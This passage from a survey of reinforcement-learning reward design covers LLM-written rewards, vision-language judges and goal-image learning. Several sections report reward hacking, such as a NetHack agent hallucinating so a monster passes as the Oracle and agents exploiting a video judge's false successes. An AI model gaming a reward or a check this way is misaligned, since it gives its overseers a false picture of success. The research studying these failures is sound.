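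They don't estimate the labour, but a rough count shows the scale. Suppose a household robot must learn 300 tasks and an engineer spends two working days writing and checking each reward. The rewards would then take 600 working days, or nearly three years. If each reward takes five attempts, with a day of training per attempt, the robot or its simulator also needs 1,500 days of training. If each finished reward has a 95% chance of being sound, independently of the others, the engineer should expect 15 faulty ones, and the chance that all 300 are sound is $0.95^{300}$, or about one in five million.

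Engineers can reduce the work by reusing code. With 20 objects and 10 places, one rule that checks whether an object is within 15 centimetres of a place covers 200 tasks. But all 200 tasks share any fault in the rule, including the incentive to throw the mug. The rule also does not cover tasks such as folding a towel or wiping a counter.

### Could one simple reward be enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that a single reward could replace this whole list. They hypothesise that intelligence and all its abilities can arise from maximising one reward in a sufficiently rich environment. For example, a squirrel that only tries to avoid hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it put them and mislead thieves.

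One of their examples is a kitchen robot with a single reward for cleanliness. To do well, it has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, handle them and remember where they are. It also has to follow conversations well enough to predict future messes, and encourage young children to make fewer. The 300 tasks then become steps towards one goal, and nobody has to write a reward for each. A person could supply the reward by inspecting the kitchen occasionally, so the designer would not need a formula for cleanliness either.

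Silver and colleagues also argue that the choice of reward may matter little for intelligence. Even an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects might learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent ways to make pebbles and found a company to collect them.

On this view, rare rewards need not prevent learning. AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go, received a reward of 0 until the end of each game and then +1 for winning or −1 for losing. It still became extremely strong and discovered new opening sequences. But AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, so every finished game had a winner, however badly both sides played. A beginner at NetHack has no such source of wins. Silver and colleagues themselves say that learning over long streams of experience is impossible without intermediate feedback, and they do not guarantee how quickly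 an agent would learn.

Learning to predict the world cannot replace a reward, because somebody still has to supply the task.

The hypothesis is about which abilities an agent acquires, and an agent can have all of them without doing what its owner wants. The pebble company would be an impressive achievement, but it would collect far more pebbles than almost anyone wants. A robot rewarded for cleanliness might learn to keep the kitchen clean by locking the family out instead of washing up. If almost any reward can produce a very capable agent, so can a badly chosen one, which makes the choice of reward more important for safety.

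### What a single number can express

The reward hypothesis, a separate claim named by Richard Sutton, is that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Silver and colleagues mention it only to distinguish it from their own claim. If the hypothesis were false, there would be tasks for which no designer could write a correct reward.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no usable reward of the standard kind, called a Markov reward. A Markov reward depends only on the current state, the action and perhaps the next state, not on earlier history. One of their counterexamples has two states and two actions. A household version would be a robot that visits the hall and then the kitchen, and can sweep or mop in each. Its owner wants it to sweep one room and mop the other, but doesn't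 mind which room gets which.

Let $h_s$ and $h_m$ be the rewards for sweeping and mopping the hall, and $k_s$ and $k_m$ the rewards for the kitchen, with any discount already included. The two acceptable policies earn $h_s + k_m$ and $h_m + k_s$. The two unacceptable ones earn $h_s + k_s$ and $h_m + k_m$. Both pairs add up to the same total, so no choice of the four rewards can make both unacceptable policies earn less than both acceptable ones.

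The difficulty disappears if the state also records what the robot did in the hall, because the designer can then reward it for doing the other job in the kitchen. Other cases are harder to fix. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If that policy is optimal, each of the three actions is optimal, so any other mix of them is optimal too, as is always playing the same one.

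Abel and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm that, for any finite environment, either constructs a suitable reward or reports that none exists. But the algorithm needs a complete description of the environment and of the task, for example as a list of all acceptable policies, and nobody has either for a kitchen seen through a camera. They prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both. A designer who doesn't know which kitchen the robot will work in may therefore have no correct reward to give it.

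Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, identify exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** the owner can compare any two options, or is indifferent between them.
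- **Transitivity:** preferences do not go round in circles.
- **Independence:** mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if one outcome is good, one middling and one bad, some gamble between the good and the bad is exactly as attractive as the middling one.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor from 0 to 1.

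The value $u$ of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues as $h$ then has the familiar form

$$u(t\cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

except that the discount can differ from step to step.

Some sensible safety requirements break these axioms. An owner violates continuity if they would not accept even a tiny chance of the robot scalding a child in return for a clean kitchen. A limit on average damage can violate independence. Suppose the owner wants as many chores done as possible with at most one broken mug a month on average. Program A does 50 chores a day and breaks one mug a month, while program B does 100 and breaks two. The owner prefers A because B exceeds the limit. If a coin toss decides whether the robot runs its program or stays switched off, A averages 25 chores a day and half a broken mug a month, while B averages 50 chores and one broken mug. Both are now within the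 limit, so the owner prefers B. The designer could instead penalize each broken mug, but the robot would then break mugs whenever the extra chores outweighed the penalty.

The first four axioms alone guarantee that some reward exists, though it may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the amount by which that step changes the value of the history so far. But as Bowling and colleagues point out, computing this reward can require remembering everything that has happened, which may be impossible for any limited agent or observer.

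### A reward that exists but nobody can write

These theorems rarely rule out a suitable reward for an ordinary chore. One exists for putting the mug in the sink, for example, but it is hard to turn what the owner wants into a program that computes that reward.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested this step in the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used. They gave a language model the code of the true reward function and had it write a detailed description. Another model then wrote a reward function from that description. They compared how the two reward functions ranked 500 recorded runs, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

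When the true reward in the traffic simulation was average speed alone, the written reward matched it perfectly. The score fell to 0.17 when the true reward also included safe distances between cars, and it was 0.21 for the diabetic patient's health risks. The researchers also had a model read the same descriptions and choose between pairs of imagined outcomes, then fitted a reward to its choices. This raised the health-risk score to 0.84, but the traffic score only to 0.20.

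## Language and vision models as reward designers

A large language model can turn a description of a task into reward code, and a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, can grade a video of a robot's attempt. If both worked well enough, designing a new reward would take little more than writing a sentence of instructions, and there would be much less reason to train agents without extrinsic rewards.

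### Writing the reward as code

The best-known method is Eureka. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, gave the language model GPT-4 a description of a task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and ran a loop:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 candidate reward functions.
2. A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each one.
3. A separate measure of the task, called the fitness function, scores each trained policy.
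4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, its score and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

The search stops after five rounds and returns the best reward it has found. Ma and colleagues ran it five times per task, training up to 400 policies for each. The record in step 4 matters because a score alone doesn't show GPT-4 which part of the reward to change. Without the record, the average result on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6%.

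Eureka's rewards beat those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten kinds of robot. If anything, the comparison favoured the experts, because Ma and colleagues used training settings that suited the human rewards. They also used Eureka, with extra training stages, to train a simulated hand to spin a pen.

The resulting code can still be odd. In one example from Ma and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote a reward for a hand turning an object and included an "angular velocity penalty" for spinning it too fast. The formula deducts about 0.2 from the reward just above the speed limit of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a speed of 1.5, so an agent loses far less reward for greatly exceeding the limit than for slightly exceeding it. The loop can keep a term like this as long as the trained policy gets a good fitness score.

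Eureka needs variables for the positions of objects and a fitness function, and the mug robot in a real kitchen has neither. On 20 of the 29 tasks, the fitness function was 1 for success and 0 for failure. Eureka shaped that sparse measure into a reward an agent could learn from, but somebody had already written the measure. Ma and colleagues also tried replacing the fitness function with a person, who typed comments on how a simulated humanoid ran. Most of 20 outside users preferred the resulting slower runner to Eureka's original one, so the fitness function evidently didn't measure something they cared about.

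A single attempt at writing a reward is unreliable. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, using small grid worlds, including one where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Agents without shaping succeeded in 2.3% of episodes. With a single reward function from Claude Haiku 4.5, the average success rate rose to 58.3%, but some runs almost always succeeded and others almost never did. Most of this variation came from differences between the reward functions the model wrote, and very little came from luck in training. One function made the same mistake as rewarding the robot arm for every step towards the sink. It gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward, and the agent walked in circles and reached the goal about 5% of the time.

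When the model could revise its code after short test runs, success rose to 97.6%. Much of that gain seems to come from warning the model about common mistakes. Success was 87.6% when the revision prompt included the warnings but no diagnosis of the particular run, and 68.6% when it included only the run's numbers. A human-written reward reached 100% on the same task, but on another task the revised rewards did far better than the human-written one.

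Short tests can also pick the wrong reward. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) copied a partly trained policy, briefly trained each copy on a different reward, and compared the results. While the policy was weak, the winner was either unstable or the reward with the most intermediate hints. Later, a reward closer to the real task won. On a simulated cabinet-opening task, starting with the hints and then switching led to a final success rate of 16%, versus 2% with the task reward alone. Results varied a lot between runs, and Wu and colleagues found no switching time that was best for every set of rewards.

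### Comparing the methods

Many variants of Eureka followed, and their developers tested them with different models, tasks and amounts of training. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, introduced a common test called BIRD and compared six published methods on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing all the rewards. Five of the methods trained 40 policies per search, and the sixth trained four.

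REvolve, a method that keeps several groups of reward functions and evolves new ones within each group, did best on three of the four task suites. Otherwise, no method consistently beat another by more than the margin of error.

The team then tested 30 design choices by adding them to existing methods on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- keeping the policy from the point in training where it earned most under its own reward, instead of the final policy
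- giving the language model a summary of the results
- ranking candidates by task success
- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation

The other 26, which included tips on reward writing and many of the team's own ideas, had small or unclear effects. A short search over combinations of simple choices produced two new methods that ranked first and second overall. One of them had no access to the benchmark score and used a vision-language model to judge its policies.

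Revision improved the policies but didn't bring the generated rewards closer to the tasks' reference rewards. The distance between the two, measured in a way that ignores potential-based shaping, fell significantly from the first round to the last in only one of 40 combinations of method and task, and rose in ten. A search can therefore raise the score without recovering the reference reward, so a high score is weak evidence that the policy will behave as the benchmark's designer expected.

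### Preferences over events in NetHack

A language model can also judge events instead of writing code. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) tried this on NetHack, the dungeon game in which winning is too rare to learn from and the score is a misleading proxy for it. On 10% to 20% of screens, the game shows a short message such as "The door opens." The researchers collected these messages from an agent's games and showed them in pairs to Llama 2, a language model from Meta, which chose the message that suggested better play, or neither.

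They then trained a small network to give each message a number $r$, so that the probability of preferring message 1 to message 2 is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit Llama's choices. For example, if one message has the number 2 and another has 0, Llama should prefer the first in 88% of comparisons. During play, the agent receives a message's number as its reward when the message appears, as long as the number is above a threshold. The reward shrinks each time the same message appears again in that game, because an agent might otherwise keep opening and closing the same door to collect it.

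Agents trained on this reward alone got a higher game score than agents trained on the score itself. They lived longer and killed more monsters, while the score-trained agents hurried down to levels they weren't ready for. A sentence in Llama's instructions could change how the agent played. When the instructions favoured gold, for instance, the agent collected about twice as much. Klissarov and colleagues call the reward intrinsic, but it does specify a task of sorts, because it is based on Llama's judgments of what good play is.

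Problems appeared when they combined it with a task reward. One task gives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down, and no earlier method had made real progress on it without human demonstrations. With both rewards, agents were recorded as succeeding about 30% of the time, but they almost never left the first level. They had learned to survive for thousands of turns until they met a yellow mold, then kill it and eat its corpse, which makes the character hallucinate and see monsters as other creatures. The agent then stayed near a monster without attacking until the monster looked like the Oracle, and the software recorded a success. Dharna and colleagues include the case in their collection of surprising AI behaviour.

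Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", meaning that two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour alone can lead to bad behaviour when combined. The warning is useful, but the task reward was already faulty because its check for the Oracle relied on appearances. Agents trained on the task reward alone never learned the trick, probably because they couldn't survive long enough. Adding Llama's reward gave agents the skills they needed. Pan and colleagues saw the same thing in their traffic simulation, where only the larger networks found the flaw.

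The check was easy to repair by counting success only when the agent wasn't hallucinating. Agents still reached the Oracle, though less often. When the researchers reworded Llama's instructions with almost the same meaning, the agent went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, even with the faulty check in place. This effect of wording is harder to deal with, because a designer comparing the two prompts could not have told which one would lead to the trick.

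### Judging success from video

NetHack describes its events in text, but a kitchen robot has only camera images. The simplest solution is to give a vision-language model the images and the instruction, ask whether the robot has succeeded, and use the answer as the reward. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent trained this way in simulation. The model often reported success before the task was complete, and the agent learned to exploit these mistakes, so its reward rose during training even though it never succeeded.

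If success is rare, even a judge with a small error rate can give most of its rewards to failures. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. An agent early in training that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will earn about one reward for success and 50 for failures, so about 98% of its rewards will be for failures.

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, trained a model specifically to grade robots' attempts at tasks. Most recorded attempts are successes, so they created failures by cutting successful videos short or changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failure if the instruction is changed to cleaning the pot. The model takes a video of a whole attempt and grades it from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

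They compared 22 models on 2,831 videos whose grades a person had checked. The larger RoboReward model was the most accurate, with an average error of 0.665 grades, equivalent to being one grade off in about two of every three videos. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini was close behind at 0.691, while Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, averaged 0.906. Accuracy varied a good deal between types of robot and scene.

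Lee and colleagues also used the grades to train a real robot arm on two tasks. The table shows its success rates.

| Source of the reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

Each figure comes from 20 trials, so 80% and 90% differ by only two trials. RoboReward was clearly useful here, but the arm started with a policy learned from demonstrations that already succeeded occasionally, which made the judge's false successes less of a problem. Starting from random movements would be a harder test.

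More recent models still have trouble following an attempt from moment to moment. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best judges were good at comparing finished attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol and two others picked the most complete attempt at least three quarters of the time, while random choice would have done so less than half the time. But when GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments within a video, it detected only 36% of the setbacks, and only a third of the setbacks it reported were real. The smaller RoboReward model detected 4%, because its five-grade scale is too coarse to register most changes.

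General-purpose models were better at detecting a dropped object than one placed carefully in the wrong spot. A mug placed neatly in the cupboard looks like progress unless the judge checks whether the instruction said to put it there. None of the judges could report that the camera view was inadequate. Most judges that compared pairs of images reported progress even when the view contained no evidence about the task. Extra cameras helped the judges built to take several views.

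These weaknesses matter more in training than when a judge only picks the best of several finished attempts, because in training the agent learns to do more of whatever the judge overrates. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on a fixed learned reward raised the success rate but also made the robot handle the wrong object more often.

### What two people saw in the videos

Two members of the BIRD team rated 257 video clips of trained policies without knowing which method had produced them. They scored how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked. Some outcomes are hard for anyone to judge from a video. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and includes the rank correlation, which measures how closely the two orderings agree.

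| Tasks | Average benchmark score | Average human rating | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care of a patient) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking, crawling) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

On the care tasks, the raters judged performance more favorably than the benchmark did. The robot arm reached the patient and held a plausible position, but the camera was often too far away to show whether the tool touched its target. Even a sharper image would not have shown the 3,000 newtons of force on the patient's arm.

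On the humanoid tasks, the raters' scores were harsher than the benchmark's written reward, and probably more accurate. The raters gave the lowest possible naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings, and they gave low scores even to the nine flailing policies with high reference rewards.

The study is small, and both raters knew its purpose. The correlation for the care tasks could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.76. The raters agreed much better on completion (0.83) than on naturalness (0.54), so naturalness would be a noisy training signal.

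The team also checked Claude Opus 5 as a judge. The raters' scores differed from the benchmark by about 0.23 on average, whether the policy was good or bad. The model's scores were about as close for weak policies, but differed by about 0.42 on average for the best ones. A search that relies on such a judge gets worse guidance as its policies improve. The model also graded clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome. The team discovered this only by watching the clips, and then rendered them again from better angles.

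### How much work is left for the designer

In a simulator that already has a sound measure of success, language models can now do most of the reward writing, often better than experts. For the 300 household tasks in the previous section, a designer could write 300 descriptions instead of spending 600 days on reward code. At 40 policies per task, the search would need 12,000 training runs, which is expensive but requires little human labour. The designer would still have to build the simulated kitchen and a correct measure of success for each task.

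In a real kitchen, a vision-language model can also provide the measure, but its mistakes become part of the reward and are harder to find than mistakes in code. An engineer who reads the mug rule might foresee that the robot will throw the mug, but a neural network has no list of conditions to read. Somebody therefore has to watch the trained robot, and add a force sensor if force matters.

A better judge would still have only the instruction to go by. "Put the mug in the sink" doesn't specify how fast the arm may move or what it may knock over. The BIRD team expects stronger reward search to widen the gap between high scores and natural behaviour unless designers make naturalness part of the objective. Designers would then again have to work out what they want and how to measure it.

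## Learning to reach goals given as images

A goal-conditioned policy can take its task from an image, such as a photograph of the mug in the sink. Training it still requires a reward, because the agent has to learn which attempts came close. A single rule that measures how well the current situation matches the goal image would work for every goal, so nobody would have to write a separate reward for each task, but the match is hard to measure.

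### Why pixel distance is a poor reward

The simplest measure of the distance between two images sums the squared differences between their pixels. Suppose the camera produces grey images of 100 by 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1. The mug covers 100 pixels and differs from its background by 0.5. If the mug is still on the counter, 200 pixels differ from the goal image, 100 where the mug is and 100 where it should be. The distance is 200 × 0.5² = 50. If the mug is in the sink but sunlight has brightened every pixel by 0.1, the distance is 10,000 × 0.1² = 100. By this measure, the failure is half as far from the goal as the success.

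Pixel distance also gives the agent little guidance. Until the mug overlaps its goal position in the image, the distance is 50 whether the mug is ten centimetres or a metre away, so moving it closer does not increase the reward. The arm covers far more pixels than the mug, so the easiest way to improve the match is to put the arm in the right place and leave the mug alone.

*Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (Nair, Pong and colleagues, 2018) tested pixel distance on a real robot arm that had to push a puck to the position shown in a goal image. A policy that learned directly from pixels, with pixel distance as its measure of success, left the puck an average of 14.9 cm from its target. The paper's own method, described below, left it 4.5 cm away.

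### Deriving a learned measure

DISCERN, the agent built by Warde-Farley and colleagues, learns its measure of similarity while it learns to act. It is based on the idea that an agent with full control of its surroundings can reach any achievable goal, so someone who sees only where the agent ended up should be able to tell which goal it had.

Mutual information expresses this as a number. Let $s_g$ be the goal and $s_T$ the situation after $T$ steps:

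$$I(s_g, s_T) = H(s_g) + \mathbb{E}\,[\log p(s_g \mid s_T)]$$

The entropy $H(s_g)$ is the uncertainty about the goal before seeing the final image, and the second term subtracts the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the mug robot has four equally likely goals (sink, cupboard, table and counter), so the entropy is 2 bits. If the robot always reaches its goal, the final image removes all the uncertainty and the mutual information is 2 bits. If it leaves the mug on the counter whatever the goal, the mutual information is 0. If the final image always narrows the four goals down to two, the mutual information is 1 bit.

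The agent can't compute $p(s_g \mid s_T)$, the true probability of each goal given the result, so DISCERN learns an estimate $q$. For any estimate,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\log p(s_g \mid s_T)] - \mathbb{E}\,[\log q(s_g \mid s_T)] = \mathbb{E}\,[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)] \ge 0$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they agree. Replacing $p$ with $q$ therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

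$$I(s_g, s_T) \ge H(s_g) + \mathbb{E}\,[\log q(s_g \mid s_T)]$$

The bound rises when the estimate improves or when the policy's results make its goals easier to identify. Warde-Farley and colleagues treat the distribution of goals as given, so they drop $H(s_g)$ and maximise the remaining term.

When goals are images, $q$ would normally have to assign a probability to every possible image. DISCERN avoids this by choosing goals from a limited set of images the agent has already seen, so $q$ only has to pick one image from that set.

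### The imitator and the teacher

Warde-Farley and colleagues describe the training as a cooperative game between an imitator and a teacher. The imitator is the policy, which receives a goal image and has $T$ steps to act. The teacher is the estimate $q$, which receives the final image and predicts which of several candidates was the goal. Both do well when the teacher gives the true goal a high probability.

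Sunlight doesn't help the players, because the imitator can't control it and so can't use it to signal the goal. The game therefore favours a measure based on what the agent can control. It also lets them ignore whatever is hard to control, which the next section discusses.

The candidate goals come from a buffer of 1,024 past images. At each step, the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding its current image, which replaces a random old one. Early in training, the buffer mostly contains situations that an unskilled policy can reach by chance. As the policy improves, it reaches new situations and some of them become goals, so the goals get harder without a designer planning it. A second version of the buffer favours images whose pixels differ from those of the rest, which greatly increased the buffer's variety.

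To compare images, a network turns each one into a list of 32 numbers, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two images is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. After each attempt, the program draws $K$ other images from the buffer as decoys. The teacher's probability for the true goal $g$ is

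$$\hat q(g \mid s_T) = \frac{e^{\beta \ell_g}}{e^{\beta \ell_g} + \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\beta \ell_k}}$$

where $\ell_g$ is the similarity between the final image and the goal, and $\ell_k$ its similarity to decoy $k$. The inverse temperature $\beta$ sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the probability. Warde-Farley and colleagues set it to $K+1$ and used four decoys.

### One update

Suppose there are three decoys, so $\beta$ is 4. The robot's final image has a similarity of 0.9 to the goal and 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to the decoys. The teacher gives the true goal a probability of

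$$\frac{e^{3.6}}{e^{3.6} + e^{0.8} + e^{0.4} + e^{0}} = \frac{36.6}{36.6 + 2.2 + 1.5 + 1} \approx 0.89$$

Training then adjusts the network to raise the logarithm of this probability. The slope of the logarithm with respect to the goal's similarity is $4 \times (1 - 0.89) \approx 0.46$, and the slopes for the three decoys' similarities are about −0.22, −0.14 and −0.10. The update therefore makes the final image more similar to the goal and less similar to the decoys, with the strongest effect on the decoy most easily mistaken for the goal.

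The policy receives a reward of $\max(0, \ell_g)$, which is 0.9 here, after the last step and 0 after every earlier step. The derivation suggests $\log \hat q$ as the reward, but Warde-Farley and colleagues found that the cosine worked better. One reason is that the decoys add noise to $\log \hat q$. If the first decoy had looked almost like the goal, with a similarity of 0.9 instead of 0.2, the probability would have dropped to 0.48 even though the robot had done equally well, while the cosine reward would have stayed at 0.9. The change is sensible, but the policy no longer maximises exactly the quantity in the bound.

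### Learning from missed goals

An untrained policy rarely reaches its goal, so it has few successes to learn from. DISCERN creates more through goal relabelling, also called hindsight experience replay. In a quarter of cases, it replaces the goal with one of the last three images from the attempt and sets the reward to 1. If the robot was supposed to put a mug in the sink but left it on the draining board, the recording is still a correct example of how to put a mug on the draining board. The teacher also trains on relabelled goals, which encourages it to treat images from nearby moments as similar.

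Warde-Farley and colleagues tested each half of this scheme alone on two Atari games, Seaquest and Montezuma's Revenge. With relabelled goals but no learned reward, the agent reached 12% and 11.4% of its goals, about as many as a random policy. Every example in that version ended in success, so the agent may have had no way to learn what failure looked like. With the learned reward but no relabelling, it reached 11.4% and 8%. These preliminary tests suggest that the agent needs both relabelling and the learned reward.

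### What DISCERN learned to reach

The main experiments compared DISCERN's reward with three others, all using the same policy network and relabelling scheme. One used pixel distance. Another used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. The last used a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish a goal image paired with itself from a goal image paired with a final image.

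The player steers a submarine in Seaquest and an explorer in Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers counted a goal as reached if the submarine or explorer ended close to its position in the goal image, within 10% of the playable area both horizontally and vertically. DISCERN reached a large fraction of the goals in both games, while none of the other rewards led to reliable success. In Seaquest, DISCERN matched the submarine's position and ignored the fish, which the player doesn't control. The test didn't count the fish either, so it measured the kind of control that DISCERN is designed to learn.

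The DeepMind Control Suite is a set of simulated physical tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Warde-Farley and colleagues used 100 goal images per task and 20 trials per goal. They made most of the goals by running the simulation for 25 steps with random actions, so the goals didn't require long plans. DISCERN did better than the other rewards on several tasks, but not all. Mendonca and colleagues list its success rates, which were highest for a simple two-jointed arm (87%) and catching a ball in a cup (77%), and lowest for a finger that spins an object (22%) and the cart and pole (21%).

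On the tasks where DISCERN scored low, it often learned to control only part of what the goal image showed. On the cart and pole, it reliably matched the position of the cart but not the angle of the pole, which gravity pulls over. With the finger, it matched the finger's pose but not the free-spinning piece, which the finger controls only indirectly. On the manipulator, a simulated arm with a gripper, no method reached more than a negligible share of its goals, although DISCERN learned to control more of the arm's movements than the others did.

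DISCERN also trained in DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D environments seen in first person. In a maze there, it learned to match the positions of the wall and horizon in the goal image, but not to go to the place the image showed. This would be a serious failure for a robot that moves around a house, because many places have a similar wall and horizon.

### Imagined goals

Nair and colleagues had published a different approach a few months earlier, reinforcement learning with imagined goals (RIG). It uses a variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent, and reconstructs the image from it. Training also keeps the latents close to a bell-shaped distribution, so the agent can draw a random latent from that distribution and practise reaching it as a goal, even if it has never seen the exact scene it represents.

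The reward at each step is minus the distance between the latents of the current image and the goal, so the agent gets feedback throughout the attempt. RIG also extends relabelling by replacing the goal in half of its training examples with a newly imagined one and recomputing the reward, so the agent can learn about many goals from one recorded movement. The rest of the relabelled goals come from later in the same attempt. In simulated pushing, this mixture worked much better than either source alone.

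RIG was efficient enough for a real robot. The arm learned to reach positions shown in images after about an hour of practice, or 10,000 steps, and the puck-pushing task took about 25,000 steps. In a simulation with two pucks, RIG beat a policy that used the pucks' true positions for both its observations and its reward. Nair and colleagues suspect that this hand-written reward, despite using perfect measurements, had local optima, situations where any small movement makes the reward worse.

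The latent distance still depends partly on appearance, because the autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole image, including things the arm can't move. *Contextual Imagined Goals for Self-Supervised Robotic Learning* (2019) identifies another weakness in RIG, which assumes that every state in its data is reachable at any time. If the family replaces its blue mug with a red one, no movement of the arm can produce an imagined scene that contains the blue mug.

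### Practising rare goals

An agent that draws its goals from past experience can get stuck, because practising familiar goals produces more familiar images. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2019) found this to be the most common failure of earlier methods. In the goals that RIG generated, the door was always closed and the puck was often at its starting position.

They trace the problem to the entropy term. Mutual information includes $H(s_g)$, the variety of the goals, and DISCERN drops it. But the policy does affect this variety, because it determines which images the agent collects. Skew-Fit restores the term by giving rare images more weight. If $q(s)$ is the estimated probability of image $s$ under the current distribution of goals, the weight is

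$$w(s) = q(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha < 0$$

Suppose a door is closed in 99 of 100 images and open in one, and treat all the closed-door images as one situation with probability 0.99. With $\alpha = -1$, each closed-door image has a weight of 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01 and the open-door image has a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The 99 closed-door weights also add up to 100, so the agent spends half its practice on the open door instead of 1%. With $\alpha = -0.5$, the open door gets about 9% of the practice, which is safer if the probability estimates are poor. Pong and colleagues prove that repeating this step makes the goals uniform over all reachable situations, under assumptions that include a well-behaved goal-reaching policy.

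A real robot arm trained with Skew-Fit in front of a door, with no goals or rewards from a person. After three hours, it occasionally opened the door to the angle shown in a test image. After five and a half hours, it succeeded almost every time, with a final success rate of 95%. With RIG alone, the arm began to open the door only after five hours. The experiment covered only one door and one kind of movement, but nobody had told the robot that doors mattered. Skew-Fit doesn't distinguish between useful and harmful rare outcomes, so a robot would also get extra practice at reaching an image of a broken mug.

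### Exploring beyond past experience

Skew-Fit favours rare images, but only ones that the agent has already seen or that are close to those it has seen. LEXA, which Mendonca and colleagues tested on 40 image goals, instead looks for situations it has not yet seen. It learns a world model from its camera images and uses the model to train two policies, an explorer and an achiever.

The explorer searches for situations where the world model is uncertain. LEXA trains several small networks to predict what happens next, each starting from different random weights, and rewards the explorer when their predictions disagree. The explorer gets no reward if they all predict that a drawer will stay shut when the arm waves in front of it, but it does if they predict that pulling the handle will move the drawer by 0, 5 and 10 centimetres. The explorer uses the world model to find actions that lead to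 such disagreement, then carries them out in the environment and adds the resulting images to the agent's experience.

The achiever practises reaching those images, mostly inside the world model. LEXA doesn't need relabelling because the model can generate new attempts at any goal. The achiever also tries some goals in the actual environment, which helps correct errors in the model.

Mendonca and colleagues compared two rewards for the achiever. One is a cosine similarity, as in DISCERN, but computed from the world model's description of the scene. The other is minus the temporal distance, a learned estimate of how many steps it takes to get from one image to another. Suppose the arm can reach its goal position in ten steps, but moving the mug takes eighty. The temporal measure gives most of the weight to the mug, whereas a visual measure gives the arm a large weight because it fills much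 of the image. A network learns the temporal measure by predicting the number of steps between pairs of images from the same imagined attempt and treating images from different attempts as the maximum distance apart.

The table shows the percentage of goals each method reached. DDL is an earlier method that also learns a temporal distance but has no separate explorer.

| Method | Kitchen | Two bins and two blocks | Four-legged robot | Two-legged walker |
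|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skew-Fit | 0.2 | 15.8 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
| DDL | 0.0 | 35.4 | 22.5 | 40.0 |
| LEXA, cosine | 6.0 | 45.8 | 56.1 | 73.1 |
| LEXA, temporal | 37.5 | 69.4 | 31.4 | 36.7 |

The cosine worked better when the goal was a pose of the robot's own body, and the temporal distance worked better when the robot had to move objects. A designer therefore still has to choose a measure that suits the kind of task. In the kitchen, LEXA sometimes completed two tasks from a single goal image, but it failed on most attempts. All of these results came from simulation. Exploration was necessary but not sufficient, since an older method that copies the actions that previously led to each image reached none of the kitchen goals, even with LEXA's explorer.

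Mendonca and colleagues also recreated DISCERN's Control Suite test. LEXA scored higher than DISCERN on all six tasks, including 36% compared with 21% on the cart and pole. The comparison is approximate because the original goals were not available and the recreated ones differed.

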